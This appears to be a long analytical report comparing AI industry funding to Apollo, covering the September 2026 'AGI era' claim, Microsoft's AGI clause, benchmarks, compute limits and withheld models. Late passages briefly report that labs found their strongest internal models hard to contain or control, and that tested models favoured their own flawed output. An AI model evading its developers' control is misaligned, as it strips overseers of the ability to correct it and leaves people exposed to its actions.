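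Governments might do more if private money ran short. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee some of the loans for AI infrastructure. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. A government that believed it was in a race could still decide it had to support them.

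Rivalry also drives the companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. An executive at Google DeepMind called the same idea a "key part of the investment thesis," Eisenhammer reports. Part of today's funding is therefore a bet on a future breakthrough, and revenue from chatbots and coding tools alone could not justify it.

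The people who make these decisions do not always answer to ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries no right to profits but gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The company also commits to weighing its shareholders' financial interests against a public mission. Founders with that much control could keep spending after other investors wanted to stop, or slow down when others wanted to go faster.

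Prestige and the hope of winning add to *V* in the rule used here, so they can sustain funding when customers do not pay enough. As with Apollo, that funding lasts only as long as the race. Nobody can say how much of the trillion dollars a year depends on these motives, but the companies that had the most to gain from customers have also told investors for years that they were racing toward AGI.

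## The "AGI era" announced in September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can carry out long tasks in ordinary computer programs. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If AGI is the AI industry's Moon landing, the Apollo pattern predicts that money and effort will start to decline at about this point.

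### What Brockman said

Brockman suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, but he did not formally declare that OpenAI had built it. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there." When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains the letters AGI only in the names of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

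Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Four days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia sells OpenAI many of its chips, so Huang had a commercial reason to welcome the news. Siegler also considers AGI a marketing term, and was disappointed that OpenAI used it so flippantly.

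### How Astra measures up

Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or gave a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In the oldest, Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. For one of the newest, the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society found no test that researchers generally accept, and nobody had yet tried Astra on some of the abilities the proposed tests cover.

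Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and returns its answers. The higher score came from running the same trained model in a harness that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, because they all get the same harness, but the higher one is closer to what customers will see, because they buy the model together with software that helps it remember. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

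OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. OpenAI has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4 percent, more than double the 18.1 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a combined index of many benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's table gives no human scores for these tests, so the results cannot show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

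Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra matched all human abilities. He told Information Age he was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, and by Levin and Maas's strict standard, one such failure would rule out AGI. But a company that wants software to do its accounts has little reason to care whether it fails at unrelated tasks that a child can do.

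Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the charter's definition, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold can therefore move while a company is trying to reach it. If a machine takes over a kind of work and the price of that work collapses, it makes up a smaller share of what people are paid for, and the remaining human work becomes a larger part of the test. That makes it hard to say when anyone has met the definition.

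It is also unclear which system is supposed to be AGI. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society notes that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to convert it into a form a computer could check. A company can therefore have several models that together do more than the one it sells.

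### The clause that gave AGI a price

For almost seven years, AGI also had financial consequences for OpenAI's largest partner. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Brockman wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that the obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus." OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The 36-page contract used the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

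OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover AGI itself. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes both terms from OpenAI's description of its structure.

A later agreement in 2023 reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profit to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This test is based on profit rather than technical ability, so a fairly ordinary system could pass if it had enough customers. Astra would have had trouble passing, because OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the quarter of the launch was $10.9 billion.

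The companies changed the terms twice more.

| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | What AGI changes for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Original partnership | OpenAI's board | Its license does not cover AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | It loses its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods, but keeps its rights to models through 2032 |
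| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the original terms, Microsoft was paying for progress toward AGI but would have lost access to the result once OpenAI reached it. *V*, the value to the sponsor, could therefore have been negative for Microsoft at the last step before AGI. A sponsor in that position would have wanted its partner to come very close to AGI without reaching it. Fortune (2025) describes reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

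OpenAI (2025) announced the October terms, which reduced that conflict by letting Microsoft use models built after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the declaration. That share was reportedly roughly 20 percent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a verified declaration under those terms would have saved it about $2 billion a quarter.

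In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed. They replaced the terms in April. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft would keep its license through 2032, but OpenAI could now license other companies too. The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's answer at the September briefing confirmed this.

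So by September, OpenAI could announce the AGI era without changing what it owed Microsoft and without a panel having to check the claim. The revised contract also makes a stall after AGI slightly less likely, because it removes Microsoft's contractual reason to fear OpenAI's success.

### Is there still an end point?

Anyone could tell when the United States had reached Kennedy's goal, but people do not agree on what AGI is. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, distinguishes several meanings of the term, including a machine as versatile as a capable adult, one that learns new skills efficiently, one that can do most paid work, and one that can invent important ideas without being told what to look for. AI could meet these definitions years apart. Bauschard calls Brockman's statement a historical claim that people can judge only in retrospect, and thinks Astra may have started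 an AGI era without being AGI.

AI companies have also chosen new goals without agreeing that they have reached the old one. The Decoder reports that in late 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. Microsoft is now pursuing "superintelligence" on its own. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, expects this to be about the most valuable technology ever, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026).

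A goal that keeps moving is more like the "preeminence in space" that James Webb wanted than the Moon landing that Kennedy paid for, because it has no obvious stopping point. But Congress spared the landing when it cut NASA's other plans, partly because everyone could see what the money was for and how close the country was to getting it. Investors in AI cannot tell whether another $100 billion will bring them to AGI, or whether they already have it, so the goal will do less to protect AI spending in a bad year.

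Some backers may still treat AGI as an end point. An investor who bought shares on the promise of AGI, and then hears from Huang that it has arrived, can reasonably ask when the profits will follow. A government racing a rival could declare victory and cut its support. Because the term is so loose, each backer can decide for itself when the goal has been met.

### The first three months

Funding showed no sign of declining after September. Anthropic held its record share sale in November, although OpenAI had trouble increasing its sales. Models also kept improving. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks. Epoch's November 11 newsletter gave the previous record as 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman thought might mark the arrival of AGI. Astra had held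 the record for less than ten weeks.

Epoch estimates that the record score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen two or three points in the 67 days between the two releases, but it rose five. The gain between just two releases is a poor guide to the trend, though. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only roughly tied with Fable 5.2 when Epoch reported its score eight days later.

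The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to customers. It tests AI systems on real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. With tools such as web search, Fable 5.2 also scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI had reported 57.2 percent for Astra, also with tools, in September.

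Progress did not stop when Brockman spoke, but three months is too short to rule out a later plateau. The companies must have begun much of the work on the November models before September, just as NASA had already built most of the equipment for the later Moon flights when Apollo 11 landed. Three months after that landing, NASA had not yet canceled any of the remaining flights, so anyone judging Apollo then would have missed its decline.

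A plateau could also begin because customers will not pay enough for the next version, as with the invented software company, and no benchmark would reveal that in advance. Brockman told Stratechery that people who use AI through chat, as most do, do not necessarily benefit from a more intelligent model, especially if they use it in place of a search engine. OpenAI is responding by trying to persuade its billion users to hand over whole tasks, such as booking a haircut or filling in forms. If most of them keep asking simple questions, better models will bring in little extra revenue from them.

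### Famous proofs and ordinary work

AI's most spectacular results in 2026 came in mathematics. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving the previous bound of 240. In November, Andreas Maier described a proof by OpenAI's models that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected *n*². An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared the same month. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 through 2025.

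A proof, like a Moon landing, has an end point, because proving a theorem again adds little. But the developers of a model that proves one theorem can use it the next day on another problem that is still worth solving. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can often check a proof line by line, so a model can produce a proof that people can trust even after many failed attempts.

Most paid work is harder to check, and the models' results on it are much less impressive. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing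 ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They did best at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

Epoch is one small employer with demanding standards, and its tasks are unusually hard to specify. A law firm or an online shop might be happy with work at 82 percent of Epoch's standard, especially if an employee could fix the rest in an hour. The test is still a useful warning, because the same models can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not, and then write a report that Epoch would not accept from its own staff. The 17-point gap between two models with almost equal index scores also shows that a general benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job.

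Google DeepMind's experience is similar. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It also reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress. The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A programmer who only steers may get far more done, so the need for human help doesn't mean the product has failed. But most changes still take some of an employee's time, even at a lab that builds the models itself and presumably knows how to use them.

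Waymo had to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable service before it could sell rides without a driver. AI companies can sell earlier because many customers are willing to supervise. Some of Astra's improvements were also in routine work, which matters more to most buyers than a bound on prime numbers. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra finished a set of computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 75 for Sol, and got more of them right. TechRepublic reports that it also did better than Sol on software engineering tasks, at about 57 percent lower cost per completed task.

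### Cheap copies

The main difference between a trained model and a Moon rocket is that the model can be reused. Each Apollo landing used up a Saturn V. A model is a very large file of numbers, which its developer can copy to thousands of computers and run on all of them at once, repeatedly, for as long as it chooses to keep the model available. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialized chips to train Astra, but it did not have to repeat the training for each new customer.

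Customers can buy Astra's work a few dollars at a time. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens a customer sends and $50 per million tokens Astra writes. Sending 200,000 tokens, enough for a long book, costs $2, and getting back a 20,000-token report costs $1, for a total of $3.

Difficult feats cost more but are still cheap by the standards of Apollo. In July 2026 Anthropic described, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, how its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher attacked HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had studied it for two years without finding the flaw. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ attempts to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers withdrew HAWK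 the next day, before anyone had put it to use.

The HAWK attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. One more Moon landing would have cost very roughly $3 billion to $5 billion in today's money, enough to pay for 30,000 to 50,000 efforts on that scale. A bank, a university department or a medium-sized software company could afford one, so the next feat has many potential buyers, whereas another Moon landing had only the US government, which had lost interest.

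The next feat may also be worth as much as the last, whereas a second Moon landing was worth less than the first. A second attack on HAWK would be worth very little, but the same model can also try to attack a different method that banks already rely on, which could be worth far more than the first attack.

The $100,000 excludes the cost of training the model, and a buyer can't judge from one success how often a similar effort would find nothing. If only one attempt in 20 worked, each success would cost about $2 million, still less than a thousandth of the cost of a landing. More importantly, cheap copies do not make the next model cheap to develop. They make a retreat less likely, because keeping a capability costs much less than creating it, but they do little to prevent a plateau.

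### The cost of checking

A customer also has to find out whether the work is any good. Suppose a freelancer charges *H* for a project. A model's attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If it fails, the customer hires the freelancer after all. Trying the model first saves money on average when

*p* × *H* > *a* + *c*.

The sponsor's rule applies here too, with the freelancer's fee as the value of success. In this example, a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an attempt by the model costs $20, and an employee spends $100 worth of time checking the work. The table uses the success rates from the Remote Labor Index and assumes that the employee always recognizes bad work.

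| Success rate | Expected saving on the freelancer's fee | Cost of the attempt and the check | Net result per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best system, October 2025) | $12.50 | $120 | Loses $107.50 |
| 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | $105 | $120 | Loses $15 |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | $206.50 | $120 | Saves $86.50 |

With these invented prices, the model becomes worth trying at a success rate of 24 percent. Improving from 21 to 41.3 percent would therefore turn a product nobody should buy for this purpose into one that saves 17 percent of the freelancer's fee. Better models can bring in new customers quite suddenly in this way, which supports the case that improvement will keep paying for itself.

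Cheaper computing helps much less. Even if the attempt were free, the necessary success rate would fall only from 24 to 20 percent, because the employee's time makes up most of the cost. If checking took twice as long, even using Fable 5.2 would lose money. Having a second copy of the model check the first might save some of that time, but the copy may approve the same mistakes, since the models Epoch tested preferred their own output to better human work.

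Brockman described to Stratechery a case where checking was easy. OpenAI had used its own model to improve the design of a computer chip, and with a month left before the deadline, the engineers had to choose between studying the model's changes and letting it make more. They had built the design process so that software could verify each change, so they let the model continue and read its work afterward. The model had made improvements that were on their list but that they would never have had time to make themselves.

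Chip design and mathematics have such automatic checks because engineers and mathematicians had spent decades building them for their own use. For a legal brief or a plan for a new product, someone still has to read the work and decide whether it is right, and a cheaper model does not lower the cost of that person's time.

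## How AI could slow or be held back while customers still pay

AI could slow or be held back even if customers are still willing to pay for it. Computing power could grow too slowly for models to keep improving at their present pace, even if developers have enough money. Companies or governments could also decide to hold the models back, much as California closed its freeways to Waymo's cars while passengers were still willing to pay. The argument from commercial demand assumes that neither will happen.

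### Why high spending is not enough

Developers have improved their models mainly by using more computing power and finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same amount. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated by Benjamin Todd in October 2026) reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training has brought roughly the same gain in performance. A developer therefore has to keep multiplying its computing power to improve at the same pace.

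Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and buys another 100,000 every year, and that the chips never improve or wear out. Its computing power grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and about 33% in the third. The first tenfold increase takes nine years and the next takes 90, even though the company spends as much each year as before.

AI companies have so far avoided this problem by spending more each year on better chips. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). For frontier language models, Epoch AI puts the growth at roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If computing power multiplies by *g* every year, a hundredfold increase takes

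ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |

A hundredfold increase in training compute is about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers can make that jump about every three years. At 1.5-fold growth a year, which Todd thinks possible from about 2029, it would take more than a decade.

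*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect AI agents. It uses the 50 percent time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organization that tests such agents. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

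In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, so a slowdown affects both factors. The result is a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

If computing power grows at half its former rate, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date when a model could do month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay was seven years.

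Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers train all sizes within a family by much the same methods, so differences between sizes come mostly from computing power. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons. But the gains leveled off somewhat in the largest models, and they do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

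The time horizon has also grown faster than their proportion implies. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months, according to 80,000 Hours, although OpenAI's computing power kept growing at a steady rate through 2025. The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. Developers may still find another method that gives a similar boost, as they have every year or two.

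### Chips, electricity and money

Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has already slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data show a possible further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

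The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to a November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and Epoch AI expects this growth in capacity to slow. Until then, companies can serve many more customers even if they cannot train better models any faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share after five years is

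20 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84 percent.

Once AI companies have nearly all the available computing power, their share can't grow much further, so their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because chips would still improve and companies could still train new models with the computing power they had.

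Chip factories may set a tighter limit than money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and it increased supply quickly by switching factory capacity from mobile phone chips to AI chips. AI chips now take up around half of its most advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that, TSMC has to build new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours suggests that even ASML's maximum output might limit growth in chip production to 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 percent more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.56-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3), close to the slowest rate in the table.

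Electricity is another constraint. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, has an estimated capacity of less than a ninth of that. Todd calculates that AI chips will use at least 4 percent of American electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level. A further tenfold increase in the chips' electricity use would bring that to 40 percent or more.

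Paying customers can help with some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model, so AI companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, and customers spending trillions of dollars on AI would give it reason to spend much more. But new factories and power plants would still take years to build. Until then, a shortage would probably raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones, as Epoch AI expects. Those users might not be worse off, since small models are improving quickly too.

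### AGI by about 2030, or much later

Because of these limits, Todd argues that AGI will probably arrive by around 2030 or take much longer. AI has improved quickly because computing power and the number of researchers have both been growing exponentially, but neither can keep growing at its present rate for much longer. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a few more increases like that across the industry would exhaust the supply of suitable people. So between about 2028 and 2032, either AI becomes good enough to pay for its own growth and do much of the research, or progress slows.

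The size of the slowdown depends on the algorithms. Todd estimates that computing power for training has grown fourfold a year while algorithms have made it go three times as far, for a combined growth of 12-fold. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold and algorithms kept their pace, the combined figure would be 4.5-fold, and two years of progress would take

ln(12²) / ln(4.5) ≈ 3.3 years.

If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as growth in computing power, it would take 6.8 years. These results roughly match Todd's own ranges of three to five years if only computing power grows more slowly, and five to seven if the research workforce does too.

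Todd very roughly estimates a 40 percent chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30 percent chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30 percent chance of everything else, including decades without it. He says these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects growth in computing power to slow gradually, but thinks AI will probably automate programming between 2027 and 2030.

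The part of the argument that predicts fast progress before 2030 has done well so far. Todd reviewed his forecasts in October 2026 and found that several had been too cautious. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had solved 94 percent. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, though, because he expected frontier AI companies to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

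Nobody can test the other half of the argument yet, because the slowdown is not expected until 2028 at the earliest. The early evidence is mixed. Growth in chip sales has fallen by more than half since 2023, as the argument implies, but the models have improved faster over the same period. A slowdown in chips may therefore not slow the models' progress for several years, and better methods might delay the effect further.

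Todd thinks the best case against fast progress is that AI might become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain poor at long, vaguely defined projects, because nobody can quickly check the results and use them for training. Once companies had automated the checkable work, revenue would stop growing, cheaper rivals would catch up, and developers would find it much harder to pay for research. Customers would still have excellent assistants, but they would improve slowly. Todd replies that AI is getting better at messy work too.

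This argument hardly depends on whether GPT-6 Astra already counts as AGI. Chip factories and power plants limit growth either way, and AI can offset those limits only if it is good specifically at improving AI.

### Can AI do its own research?

If better algorithms kept tripling each year what developers can do with the same computing power, in 4.2 years developers could do a hundred times as much without buying more chips. But someone has to find those algorithms, and the easy ones are found first. If human researchers become too scarce, AI might do the research instead. Todd thinks this could compress three to five years of progress into less than one.

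For that to happen, AI has to speed up most of the research process. Todd gives the example of a software engineer who spends half her time writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, her overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

If a programmer spends half her time coding, even instant coding would only double her output, because she still has to decide what to build and coordinate with other people. An AI researcher also has to wait for experiments to run. If AI generates ten times as many ideas and the lab has the same number of chips for testing them, most of the ideas will have to wait. The AI also runs on chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments.

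Whitfill and colleagues built the strongest version of this objection into their model by assuming that computing power, not labor, limits the discovery of algorithms. That assumption rules out runaway progress from AI systems doing research. They acknowledge that it is contestable, and if it is wrong, their forecast of long delays is too pessimistic.

The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's staff estimated in surveys that AI sped up coding 1.25-fold and, seven months later, fourfold. OpenAI reports that its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. These are signs of heavy use, but people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and a researcher who runs ten times as many agents may not make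 ten times as many discoveries.

Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress as of October 2026. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Gemini 4 Argon, one of its newest models, scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help a major factor in its gains. Both accounts can be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace steady.

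Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers saw that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

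AI will probably soften the effect of a slowdown in computing power, since it already does so much of the labs' programming. The evidence that it could fully offset the slowdown is much weaker, and the best of that evidence is secret.

### Models that companies keep back

Companies can also decide not to sell a model that works. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded from the public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

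The general public waited about two months, until June 9, when Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI. This is mildly reassuring, but a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies. It also cannot show whether the safeguards worked or the danger was smaller than Anthropic had feared.

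This report's rule for when a sponsor pays can explain both decisions. Suppose a company could earn $10 billion by releasing a model, but the release has a 3 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $400 billion. The expected loss is $12 billion, so the company withholds the model even though customers would pay for it. If safeguards cut the chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $4 billion and the company releases the model. A delay like the one with Mythos therefore ends when safeguards bring the expected loss below what the company would earn.

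AI companies may not always release their strongest models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

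Anthropic had already described one such model, the unreleased "Model 2", in a risk report in August. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built it for specialized internal work, considered it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would speed up other developers.

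If companies never released their best models, customers would see a plateau, because the models they could buy would stop improving. Researchers would not call this stagnation, since progress would continue in the laboratory. A company might still use its secret model to design cheaper or more reliable public ones, or sell the results of the model's work, such as a new drug. Customers would then get some of the benefit without using the secret model.

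A company that keeps a model secret also gives up the revenue from selling it, so it has to justify the cost through its own use of the model. If it uses the model mainly to build a still better secret model, investors have to keep funding the work without much new revenue. Commercial demand would then do little to sustain progress at the frontier, even if the company's public models were selling well.

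The public might not know for some time whether a company had stopped improving its models or had only stopped releasing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power. With these figures, outsiders could at least tell which had happened.

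### Limits that companies might agree on

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

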